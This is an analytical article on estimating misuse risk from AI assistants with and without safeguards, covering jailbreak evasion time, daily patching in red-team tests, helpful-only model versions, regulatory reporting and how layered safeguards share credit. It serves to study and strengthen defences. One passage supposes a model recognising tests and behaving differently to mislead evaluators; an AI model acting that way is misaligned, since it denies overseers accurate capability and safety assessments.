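A developer can make evading safeguards a recurring effort rather than a one-off one by closing the gaps that people find. The hypothetical developer in the safety case does this every 24 hours. An actor who takes six weeks to find a method, and gets two weeks' worth of answers from it before the developer closes it, spends about three times as long on evasion as on productive work over a long attempt, which is the ratio in the original example. Clymer and colleagues had to adapt their red-team test to account for patching, because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak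 could work through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before the daily patch, whereas a real attacker would need the answers over months. In the test, the developer therefore also patches after every three fulfilled requests, because its experts judge that a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day.

An analyst can use published times in the same calculation. A system that took AISI's experts over 7 hours to break would delay a novice ten times as slow by about nine working days, or 0.4 months. In the example, with no patching and no account bans, average success would fall from 12% to 10.4% and R(post) would be $208 million. The safeguards could then remove only $32 million of the $240 million in expected harm, unless the developer also finds and closes the gaps.

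Differences between people in E(r) also affect the result. Suppose half the actors find a published jailbreak at once and the other half need four months, so that the average delay is still two months. Average success is 12% in the first group and 2% in the second, which makes 7% overall and an R(post) of 140 million. Using the average delay for everyone would give 120 million. The first group gains more from the shorter delay than the second loses from the longer one, because someone who gives up after one month can't have less than a zero chance of success.

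### When R(post) falls below R(none)

If evasion is slow enough, the formulas can make the safeguarded assistant look safer than no assistant. Suppose, in an example that is not from the safety case, that evasion takes 15 times the productive time. The safeguarded curve then grows by 4%/16 = 0.25 percentage points a month, half the rate for people without the assistant. Average success is 0.75%, R(post) is $15 million a year, and residual uplift is 15 − 30 = −$15 million a year. Residual uplift becomes negative when evasion takes more than seven times the productive time, because at seven times the curve grows by 4%/8 = 0.5 percentage points a month, the same rate as without the assistant.

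The negative figure comes from assuming that attackers keep using the assistant even when they would do better with the tools they had before. Those tools are still available after the assistant is released, so attackers can use them instead. Risk then returns to 30 million and residual uplift to 0, however strong the safeguards are.

An analyst can build this into the model by using the higher of the p_post and p_none curves for each length of attempt. The correction leaves the original figure of 60 million unchanged, since the safeguarded curve is above the no-assistant curve throughout. It raises the figure for the two-month delay from 120 million to 125 million, because people with only one month would use other tools and keep their 0.5% chance.

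Some attackers may not realise that the assistant is slowing them down. If everyone in the example wasted a month on it and then switched to other tools, the one-month actors would fail and the five-month actors would have a 2% chance of success. R(post) would be 20 million, so slightly negative uplift could be a real effect. But a developer can hardly rely on this, since attackers could learn from one another that the assistant isn't useful.

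*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* treats zero as the natural limit, on the grounds that robust safeguards would eliminate the harm from a given model. Its estimates otherwise leave out evasion and describe attackers who already have access to the model's capabilities. Anterola and colleagues' adjustment for release conditions could produce the same false benefit as the time shift. If an analyst multiplied all the harm in the pre-mitigation scenario by 0.05, the 240 million would become 12 million, again below the 30 million without the assistant. Multiplying only the 210 million that the assistant adds would avoid this.

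In the model, a safeguarded assistant affects risk only by changing how much time attackers need, so the model can't capture the benefit of an assistant that helps defenders.

### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say some are false but that an analyst can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs so that any error overstates the risk. They do not say whether each assumption overstates or understates the risk, but in most cases the formulas show which.

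1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks. The total leaves out anyone who succeeds faster, so it is too low if such people exist. An unsafeguarded assistant could make this more common by compressing a long project into a few days. The straight lines in the example ignore this assumption and so err in the cautious direction. With the safeguards, a one-month attempt contains only a week of productive work, which would never be enough under a strict two-week minimum, and R(post) would be 50 million instead of 60 million.

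2. A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly over time. The estimate is too low if the assistant attracts people who would not otherwise have tried, and too high if the safeguards put people off. The even spread has no effect on the yearly total.

3. Each attempt is independent of the others. If one success inspires or instructs imitators, the estimate is too low. If a failed attack alerts the police to the next one, it is too high. When attempts merely tend to succeed or fail together, the average harm stays the same, but the bad years are worse.

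4. The assistant affects risk only through the time that an attempt requires. The estimate is too low if the assistant also makes successful attacks more damaging, or if quick progress persuades people to continue longer than they had planned. It is too high if repeated refusals make them give up early.

5. Actors make the same requests as they would to the unsafeguarded assistant, in the same order, and only spend more time on evasion. This makes the estimate too low, because a real attacker can skip the questions that the safeguards block best and find those answers elsewhere. It is also the assumption that allows R(post) to fall below R(none).

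6. Actors aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more. The estimate is too low if someone who has found a jailbreak can use a large batch of answers before the developer closes the gap.

For the last assumption, Clymer and colleagues recommend using an upper bound on the number of requests, Q, to keep the safety case conservative. This works in the red-team test because a larger allowance lets testers get more out of a jailbreak before the next patch. In the shift rule, it can have the opposite effect. In the example, an actor makes 10 requests a month and each requires 0.3 months of evasion. If the analyst sets Q at 20 and leaves the rest unchanged, the same progress appears to require twice as many requests. Evasion then takes six times the productive time, and R(post) falls from 60 million to about 34 million. With Q at 5, it rises to 96 million. A high Q is cautious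 in the formula only if the analyst also assumes that more answers mean faster progress and raises p_pre to match.

An assumption that is cautious for estimating total risk can also be incautious for estimating the difference between scenarios. If an analyst deliberately overestimates how well people do without the assistant, R(none) will be too high and residual uplift too low. For example, raising p_none from 0.5% to 0.8% a month would raise R(none) to 48 million and reduce residual uplift from 30 to 12 million. A conservative estimate of uplift uses a low p_none and a high p_post.

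### How far to trust the result

Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They chose a simple approach that people can understand, and they think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. But they want readers to treat the result with caution where a safety case depends heavily on the model's details.

The shape of the success curve is one such detail, because a long project may offer little chance of success until most of its steps are complete. Suppose p_pre still reaches 20% after five months but follows the curve 0.8% × t², so that it is only 0.8% after one month. R(pre) falls from 240 to 208 million. If evading the safeguards still triples the effort needed, R(post) falls from 60 to 13 million. That is below the risk without the assistant, so attackers would go back to other tools and residual uplift would be zero, compared with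 30 million under a straight line. Both curves give a 20% chance of success after five months without safeguards, so a trial that records success only at the end can't distinguish between them.

The other inputs are no easier to estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes a comparable calculation, with real estimates, for individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It combines six quantities, from the number of people with relevant training to the number who would die if an outbreak took hold. The first estimate is a baseline. The second assumes that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise influenza and helps them plan an attack, with no further mitigations in place.

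| | Baseline | With AI, no further mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% interval for expected deaths | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

The two rows of expected deaths correspond roughly to R(none) and R(pre), although the comparison is with future AI in general, not one company's assistant. Each interval's highest value is more than 200 times its lowest, and the top of the baseline interval is well above the central estimate with AI. The two estimates share several inputs, such as how many people would die, and an input that is too high inflates both. The sevenfold increase may therefore be more reliable than either total, and the overlap between the intervals does not imply that AI might make no difference. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records)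 reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 2,000 deaths without AI and 8,000 with it, a fourfold increase. They agreed with Righetti about the baseline but estimated half as much added harm.

The formula in the safety case produces a single number, and reporting only that number hides this kind of uncertainty. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each input. They fit a distribution to each set of answers and run Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw random values for all the inputs and calculate the resulting risk. The result is a range of outcomes and their probabilities, so an analyst can report, for example, a 10% chance that yearly damage will exceed a billion dollars.

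Their method also relaxes some of the six assumptions. They separately estimate the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the chance of success and the damage per success, and ask how AI changes each one. This captures effects that the time-based model leaves out, but it requires more expert judgement. They acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI to check the results against. Where the harm is frequent enough to count, as in cybercrime, they suggest comparing the forecasts with what happens. For example, if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures showed no change, it would be clear that something was wrong.

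With inputs this uncertain, it can be more useful to start from an acceptable risk and calculate how strong the safeguards would have to be. Anterola and colleagues do this for cyberattacks assisted by a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Under their central assumptions, keeping the added harm below a billion dollars a year would require safeguards and access limits to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. They chose the input values themselves for illustration, and they present the figure as a target for auditors to test, not as evidence that any existing safeguards meet it.

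To keep R(post) at or below $40 million in the example, a developer could allow an average success rate of at most 2%. The safeguarded curve could then rise by no more than about 0.67 percentage points a month, so evasion would have to take at least five times the productive time. With 10 requests a month, each answer would have to require at least half a month of evasion, which a red team can test directly.

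## Which difference answers which question

From the three risks, the developer in the invented example can calculate that its safeguards prevent 180 million dollars of expected harm a year and that the release adds 30 million. Both figures are correct, but anyone who mistakes one for the other will misjudge both the safeguards and the release.

### Why measuring safeguards requires R(pre)

The argument for measuring safeguards by R(pre) − R(post) has three premises and a conclusion:

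1. The public has the same model in both scenarios.
2. The same people could misuse it, in the same world, with the same rival models, police and hospitals.
3. The scenarios differ only in whether the developer's safeguards are in place.
4. Any difference in risk between the scenarios is therefore the effect of the safeguards.

Comparing the safeguarded assistant with no assistant can't show how much the safeguards reduce risk. Suppose releasing the safeguarded assistant raises expected harm from 30 million dollars a year to 31 million. The model may be too weak to help anyone much, in which case R(pre) is also 31 million and the safeguards achieve nothing. Or the model may be very dangerous, with an R(pre) of 1,030 million, and the safeguards may remove nearly all of the added risk. Residual uplift is 1 million in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing R(pre).

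The model is the same in both scenarios by definition, but an evaluator may have to test two different versions of it. Bowen and colleagues checked how much this matters by making helpful-only versions of several open-weight Llama 3 models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the refusal rate on a standard list of harmful requests fell from 85% to 6%, while accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions stayed at 64%. This is good evidence that refusals can change greatly without a change in knowledge. On open-ended questions, a 3-billion-parameter model refused less often after the change (3% instead of 84%) but also gave fewer correct answers (8% instead of 18%). Bowen and colleagues trusted these scores less, and their automated grader was sometimes inconsistent. If the drop in correct answers was real, the change also made the model less capable, and a comparison based on the helpful-only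 version would understate what the safeguards achieve.

The argument requires the population of possible attackers to be the same in both scenarios, but the number of attempts can differ. An unsafeguarded assistant might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. The missing safeguards would have caused these extra attempts, so preventing them is part of the safeguards' effect. A calculation that fixes the number of attempts, as Clymer and colleagues' does, will miss this part.

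Holding the rest of the world fixed is more artificial. The figure of 180 million dollars compares the safeguarded assistant with an unsafeguarded one that stays available all year. A developer that released a dangerous assistant without safeguards would probably withdraw it after the first disaster, if not before. If it did so after three months and risk fell at once to the level without the assistant, expected harm for the year would be 82.5 million dollars. Safeguards that keep it to 60 million would then prevent only 22.5 million.

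Safeguards can also do harm. Filters that stop an attacker from finding flaws in hospital software may also stop the people trying to repair it. If the safeguards in the example prevented 190 million dollars of misuse but blocked defensive work worth 10 million, the difference would still be 180 million. This is the net effect of all the safeguards together, so it does not show how much any single one contributed.

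The argument is sound if the three premises hold, but an analyst cannot guarantee in practice that they do. An estimate of the safeguard effect is only as reliable as the estimate of what would happen if the developer released the assistant without safeguards.

### Two models with equally effective safeguards

Even a perfect estimate of the safeguard effect leaves the release decision open. Consider two invented models, with risks in millions of dollars a year:

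| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| R(none) | 30 | 30 |
| R(pre) | 40 | 1,030 |
| R(post) | 31 | 130 |
| Unmitigated uplift | 10 | 1,000 |
| Safeguard effect | 9 | 900 |
| Residual uplift | 1 | 100 |
| Share of the added risk that safeguards remove | 90% | 90% |

Each set of safeguards removes 90% of the risk its model would otherwise add. B's safeguards prevent a hundred times as much harm as A's, but B still adds $100 million of expected harm a year, while A adds $1 million. To match A, B's safeguards would have to remove 99.9% of the added risk.

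Model B ranks far ahead by safeguard effect, but model A ranks far ahead by residual uplift. A developer could advertise a large safeguard effect by making its model more dangerous while keeping its safeguards equally effective in percentage terms.

The percentage by which safeguards reduce risk also depends on the denominator. A's safeguards remove 90% of the risk that A adds but only 22.5% of R(pre), because most of the 40 million in R(pre) would exist without the assistant. B's safeguards remove 90% of the risk that B adds and 87% of R(pre). The share of added risk is the better measure of how well safeguards work, since safeguards on an assistant can't prevent attacks that don't use it.

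### Matching the questions to the differences

| Question | Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the safeguards worth their cost? | R(pre) − R(post) | 9 | 900 |
| May the developer release the model behind an interface? | R(post) − R(none), against a threshold | 1 | 100 |
| May it publish the weights, and how well must it guard them? | R(pre) − R(none) | 10 | 1,000 |
| How much harm must society prepare for? | R(post) | 31 | 130 |

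Suppose a set of safeguards costs 20 million dollars a year in staff, computing and legitimate requests refused. The safeguards are easily worth the money for B, where they prevent 900 million dollars of harm, but not for A, where they prevent 9 million. This assumes that the developer would otherwise release the model without safeguards. If it would otherwise withhold B, the safeguards prevent no harm, and they are valuable because they make a release possible. The developer must then weigh the benefits of releasing B against the cost of the safeguards plus the 100 million dollars of harm that B still adds.

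For release behind an interface, where users send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the weights, the relevant figure is residual uplift. With a threshold of 50 million dollars a year for added risk, A would pass even without safeguards, and B fails with them. The developer can work out how good B's safeguards would have to be:

required share of added risk removed = 1 − threshold / unmitigated uplift = 1 − 50/1,000 = 95%

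R(pre) is useful for setting a target for the safeguards, even though it cancels out of the test for whether B may be released.

If the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards, so the developer should assume that people will have the unsafeguarded model. That model adds 10 million dollars of expected harm a year for A and 1,000 million for B. At the same threshold, the developer could publish A's weights but not B's. An uplift trial for this decision should give the treatment group a model without safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, describes uplift trials as a direct measure of marginal uplift. Even such a trial may underestimate the uplift from published weights, since users can train the model further and the developer can't recall it.

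Theft of the weights has a similar effect. If someone stole and published B's weights before its release, expected harm would rise by 1,000 million dollars a year. If B was already available with safeguards, expected harm would rise from 130 million to 1,030 million. That increase of 900 million is the harm the safeguards had been preventing. A 1% yearly chance of such a leak adds about 9 million dollars of expected harm a year, nine times what A adds in normal use. A thief who kept the weights would help fewer attackers, but those attackers might be far more capable than the novices in the model.

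For models that can help people make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that every developer argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm through the product or through stolen weights. The product part concerns residual uplift, and the theft part concerns unmitigated uplift. A developer with excellent filters could meet the product part and still fail on theft, because filters don't protect the weights.

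### When the level of risk matters

Some decisions depend on R(post) itself. Stronger computer security in hospitals, for example, reduces the damage from all attacks, including those carried out without the assistant. A measure that halved the damage from every successful attack would save 65 million dollars a year with B available and 15.5 million with A. A government that considered only the harm B adds would value the measure at 50 million and might spend too little on it.

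A limit on society's total risk also applies to the level of risk. If a government will tolerate 50 million dollars of expected harm a year, the world with A is within the limit at 31 million and the world with B is over it. But if other companies' models had already raised R(none) above the limit, withholding the next assistant wouldn't bring the total back within it.

### Comparing with a weaker model

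A developer may find it hard to say what 100 million dollars of residual uplift means for a release. Clymer and colleagues suggest a more familiar comparison. Their hypothetical developer tries to show that the safeguarded assistant is about as risky as a less capable, unsafeguarded model in a lower tier of the company's safety framework. The developer first has to turn the framework's verbal tiers into numbers.

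Suppose the company calls a model "low" risk if it adds at most 20 million dollars a year without safeguards, "medium" up to 150 million, and "high" above that. B is high-risk without safeguards, but with them it adds 100 million, as much as an unsafeguarded medium-risk model might. If the company already releases medium-risk models without safeguards, it can argue that releasing B with safeguards is no worse.

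The two models are equivalent only as long as B's safeguards work and its weights are secure. A jailbreak could raise the risk B adds from 100 million dollars a year to 1,000 million, but it would not change the risk from the weaker model, which has no safeguards. The comparison therefore supports releasing B behind an interface, but it does not justify protecting B's weights as lightly as the weaker model's.

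### The four cases of Bowen and colleagues

Bowen and colleagues reached a similar division of questions in March 2025 without estimating expected harm. They sorted models by whether the unsafeguarded version has dangerous capabilities and whether the safeguarded version consistently refuses dangerous requests:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses consistently | Likely safe behind an interface and as published weights |
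| Not dangerous | Often complies | May still be safe, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| Dangerous | Refuses consistently | May be safe behind an interface, with restrictions and protected weights |
| Dangerous | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any deployment |

The table shows why neither test is enough to guide every decision. Two models that refuse equally well may need very different security for their weights, and the public may be able to safely use only one of two equally dangerous models. But sorting models into two categories hides the size of each risk. B could refuse consistently in tests and still add $100 million in expected harm a year, because some attackers would persist until they got past the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues allow for this by treating test results for the safeguarded model as a lower bound on the harm it could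 do.

They tried the method on four models that have since been superseded: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. As outsiders, they had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions were written to test relevant knowledge but were harmless enough that the models almost never refused to answer. To test refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe.

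| Model | Accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 45% | 10–15% |

If an accuracy above 60% counts as dangerous, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any deployment, o1 might have been safe behind an interface, and the other two might have been safe even with published weights. If the limit is 80%, none of the four is dangerous, and GPT-4o's weak refusals matter mainly as a warning about its successors. GPT-4o and o1 had similar capabilities, so a test of capability alone would have missed the difference between them.

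The case study illustrates the method better than it measures the models' risk, and Bowen and colleagues say its results aren't definitive safety assessments. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 66%, and a rate of 10 to 15% means a model answered only four to six requests. The study also included no equivalent of the no-assistant scenario. An accuracy of 70% on chemistry questions doesn't show how much better an attacker would do with the model than with a textbook, so the study had no risk-based reason to choose between limits of 60% and 80%.

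### Is one good argument enough?

Bowen and colleagues consider an objection to testing a model both with and without safeguards. A developer tests a model to show that it is safe to release, and one convincing argument is enough. If the unsafeguarded model can't help anyone cause serious harm, the developer has no need to test refusals. If the safeguards reliably stop misuse, it doesn't matter what the model could do without them. Their survey found that Anthropic relied mainly on showing that its models lacked certain dangerous capabilities, while Google emphasised that its models refused more often than before.

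They reply that tests should also guide a developer's strategy. Testing the refusals of a harmless model shows whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one. Testing the capabilities of a model with strong refusals shows what could happen if the safeguards fail, and how much security the weights need.

Admittedly, a single argument can justify a single release. Model A adds only 10 million dollars of risk without safeguards, so with a threshold of 50 million, its developer could release it without measuring its safeguards. The objection is weaker for a model like B. A developer that uses Clymer and colleagues' method still has to test the assistant without safeguards, because the method calculates R(post) from the unsafeguarded assistant's success curve.

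An argument that looks sufficient may also be wrong. Evaluators may not have brought out the model's full ability, or the red team may have missed an easy way around the safeguards. If each argument had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, both would be wrong only one time in a hundred. But the errors may not be independent, because a model that recognised tests and behaved differently in them could mislead evaluators about both its capabilities and its refusals.

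Testing without safeguards may require a developer to create a helpful-only model, which someone could steal. Bowen and colleagues answer that the developer can restrict access to the model and secure it well. The evaluation plan for a model like B has to include that security, because a leak would cost 900 million dollars a year.

### What the European code requires

Bowen and colleagues wanted governments to require reporting on both versions, with full details going to public safety institutes when publishing them would be dangerous. They found support in the second draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which required a developer's report to compare a model's assessed risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations".

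The final code changed the wording. The text in *AI Act Documents* requires a developer to compare the risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited". Eliciting a model's full ability is not quite the same as removing its safeguards. According to the summary of the code's appendix in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods, which may include further training, and match the capabilities of potential misusers. A company could satisfy this with a helpful-only model. It could also argue that the likely misusers are unskilled, and so put less effort into its own testing, which would lower its estimate of R(pre).

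The code also requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. Models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model are exempt. Evaluators with this access could check R(pre) directly, whereas Bowen and colleagues had to infer it from a model that refuses.

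The code's rules on protecting weights also fit the distinction between these differences. A developer doesn't have to apply them to a model that is less capable than at least one model with published weights. This is presumably because stealing such a model would add little to what thieves could already download, so its uplift over the current world is small even without safeguards.

Under the code, companies may express risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or numbers. One of the code's examples is a rating such as "moderate" or "critical", and another combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. Readers can subtract one risk from another only when both are given as numbers. With the invented tiers above, safeguards would move a model from "high" to "medium" whether they cut added risk from 1,000 million dollars to 100 million or from 160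 million to 140 million.

The full reports go to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Companies publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the summary may omit sensitive details. The public may therefore see high-level descriptions of the risk and the safeguards but no comparison between them.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume a company following the code complies with the AI Act. The Act itself requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, whether or not they sign the code. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the rules have applied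 since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026.

### What companies report

The survey by Bowen and colleagues gives a picture of company reporting at the beginning of 2025:

| Company and models | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed thresholds | None |
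| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | Capability tests, and a statement that refusals had increased |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on weapons that did not specify the version | Same sentence |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | None | A brief test on topics such as crime and fraud |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None | None |

Only OpenAI's report on o1 covered both the safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions in detail. Outside evaluators, including AISI and the research organisation METR, had mostly tested models with their safeguards in place, possibly because companies gave them no other access.

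Anthropic has since begun to report on both. Its system cards contain capability results from models without safeguards, and its Risk Reports add an assessment of the safeguards. The company introduced the Risk Reports in February 2026 and planned to publish them every three to six months. In the first one, Anthropic said it would discuss its deployment safeguards and security controls as well as the properties of its models. Under its policy, Anthropic must also explain in the reports whether it believes the benefits justify the risk.

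The two kinds of result are in different units. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model has probably crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It then lists the safeguards and reports that Anthropic judges catastrophic risk in this category to be "very low but not negligible". The threshold describes what the model can do without safeguards, while the rating describes the risk that remains with them, so a reader can tell that Anthropic considers the safeguards important but can't calculate how much risk they remove.

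Verbal ratings also make corrections hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic revised its February assessment in August because it had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, which ran without the filters. The assessment had treated this part of the deployment as safeguarded when it was closer to the pre-mitigation scenario. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". Without numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the correction raised the estimate by 10% or by a factor of ten.

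Critics still see the reports as progress. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits the August edition with a lot of new information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI also values the added transparency but notes that the reports rely largely on the company's own account. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its independent oversight trust request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers.

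The 2025 survey predates OpenAI's and Google's 2026 system cards, so it can't show what they report. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company first determines whether a model has reached a critical capability level, and then whether it needs further mitigations "to reduce the risk to an acceptable level". Its tests of those mitigations "could take into account" how likely people are to get around them and the consequences if they did. The quoted passages don't commit the company to publishing a figure for risk before or after the mitigations.

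Even with a common unit, the results for the two versions would not be directly comparable if companies tested them against different kinds of attackers. If experienced biologists tested the unsafeguarded model and novices tested the safeguarded one, part of the difference in results would come from the testers' skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends that evaluators be more specific about whom their tests represent, so that outsiders can examine the assumptions and compare results between systems.

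## Dividing the credit among safeguards

The safeguards in the invented example together remove 180 million dollars of expected harm a year. A developer deciding which of them to keep, protect or improve also needs a figure for each one. Suppose there are only two, refusal training and a classifier, and an analyst has estimated the risk with every combination:

| Safeguards in place | Expected harm, millions of dollars a year |
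|---|---|
| None | 240 |
| Refusal training only | 160 |
| Classifier only | 80 |
| Both | 60 |

Refusal training removes $80 million of harm if the developer adds it to an unguarded assistant, but only $20 million if the classifier is already there. The classifier removes $160 million if it comes first and $100 million if it comes second. Together the safeguards remove $180 million, but the two larger figures add up to $240 million and the two smaller ones to $120 million. The sums differ from the total because either safeguard alone could prevent $60 million of the same harm, which the first sum includes twice and the second leaves out.

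### Three ways to assign credit

| Method | Refusal training | Classifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Leave-one-out | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Shapley value | 50 | 130 | 180 |

The add-one-in figure is the harm a safeguard prevents when no others are in place. It suits a developer that has no safeguards yet and can afford to build one.

The leave-one-out figure is the extra harm that would follow if one safeguard failed and the others kept working. It is the right figure for deciding whether to drop a safeguard or how carefully to guard against its failure. But it can't be used to judge several safeguards at once. If a developer runs two identical filters, each has a leave-one-out figure of zero, but removing both for that reason would eliminate all the protection the filters provide.

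A safeguard's Shapley value is the average amount it removes across every order in which the developer could add the safeguards. Lloyd Shapley introduced the measure in 1953 to share out the gains from cooperation. Refusal training removes 80 million if it comes first and 20 million if it comes last, so its average is 50 million. The classifier removes 160 million if it comes first and 100 million if it comes last, so its average is 130 million. These averages always add up to the total that the safeguards remove together, which makes them useful for dividing a budget or a published result among several teams.

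Shapley values are a poor guide to whether to drop a safeguard. Suppose refusal training costs 30 million dollars a year, mostly in legitimate requests refused, and has a Shapley value of 50 million. By that measure it looks worth keeping, but dropping it would save the developer 30 million and raise expected harm by only 20 million.

Shapley values also depend on what counts as one safeguard. Suppose the classifier consists of an input filter and an output filter, and either filter alone works as well as both together. If the analyst lists them separately, each filter gets 70 million and refusal training gets 40 million instead of 50 million, even though the assistant is the same.

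Some safeguards work only in combination. Account bans achieve nothing unless something detects suspicious requests, so their add-one-in figure may be zero even if they are valuable alongside a classifier. An analyst needs an estimate for every combination of safeguards to capture all such effects. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues has six kinds of safeguard, which makes 64 combinations. The leave-one-out figures require only seven estimates, one with all six safeguards in place and six with a different one removed each time.

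### Risk achievement worth

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with the parts of a power station. *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) develops measures of how much design features and human actions help to control and reduce risk, to help operators decide where to concentrate upgrades and inspections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013) defines a component's risk achievement worth as the increase in risk if the component had failed or were always unavailable. An analyst may state the increase as a difference or as a ratio.

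Stated as a difference, risk achievement worth is the leave-one-out figure. As a ratio, it is the risk without the component divided by the risk with it:

- Classifier: 160/60 = 2.7
- Refusal training: 80/60 = 1.3

Losing the classifier would multiply the total risk by 2.7, so the developer should protect it more carefully than the refusal training. Ratios of total risk understate each safeguard's effect on the assistant's own contribution, because total risk includes the 30 million dollars of harm that would occur without the assistant. Residual uplift would rise from 30 million to 130 million dollars without the classifier, a ratio of 4.3, and to 50 million dollars without refusal training, a ratio of 1.7.

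The NRC's glossary also defines risk reduction worth, the fall in risk if a component became perfectly reliable. Either a perfect classifier or perfect refusal training would stop all misuse of the assistant and bring the risk down to 30 million, so the two are equal by this measure. The developer should therefore take most care to keep the classifier running, but put new effort into whichever safeguard is easier to improve.

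None of these figures accounts for how likely a safeguard is to fail. If the classifier has a 5% chance of being useless for a year, that risk adds 5 million dollars of expected harm. If refusal training has a 50% chance of being useless for a year, that risk adds 10 million, even though refusal training has a much lower risk achievement worth.

### When bypass rates multiply

Calculating the joint effect of safeguards from separate tests takes less work than testing every combination, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose refusal training and a classifier each let through 10% of harmful requests when tested separately. Multiplying these rates gives a joint rate of 1%, which is correct only if the classifier also lets through 10% of the requests that have already got past refusal training. If it lets through half of those, the joint rate is 5%.

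Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two safeguards that face the same requests. If they let through shares p₁ and p₂, then

joint bypass rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With two rates of 10%, the formula becomes 1% + ρ × 9%. A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the joint rate, to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. If one method defeats both safeguards and nothing else defeats either, the correlation is 1 and the joint rate is 10%, so the second safeguard adds nothing.

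The gap between independent and correlated failures grows with the number of layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. The paper is about training AI systems to behave safely, but the arithmetic also applies to misuse safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "independent and overlapping" layers of defence, so that some still work when one fails. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often.

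Failures can be correlated even when the safeguards have nothing in common, because the same attackers face all of them. Suppose half the attackers are skilled and get 19% of their requests past each of two safeguards, while the rest get 1% past each. Each safeguard then lets through 10% on average, assuming both groups send the same number of requests. If the two safeguards fail independently for any given attacker, 1.8% of requests get past both, compared with the 1% found by multiplying the averages. Nearly all of those requests come from skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues account for this in their risk models by making steps that share a cause, such as the attacker's skill, depend on a common variable.

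Independent safeguards would produce almost the same overlap as the 60 million dollars in the example, so the overlap is not evidence of correlated failure. It arises because whichever safeguard comes second has less harm left to prevent. The unguarded assistant adds 210 million dollars of harm. Refusal training alone leaves 130 million of that, or 62%, and the classifier alone leaves 50 million, or 24%. If the safeguards cut added harm independently, together they would leave 62% × 24% = 15% of it, or about 31 million. Adding the 30 million that would occur anyway gives an R(post) of 61 million, close to the 60 million in the table.

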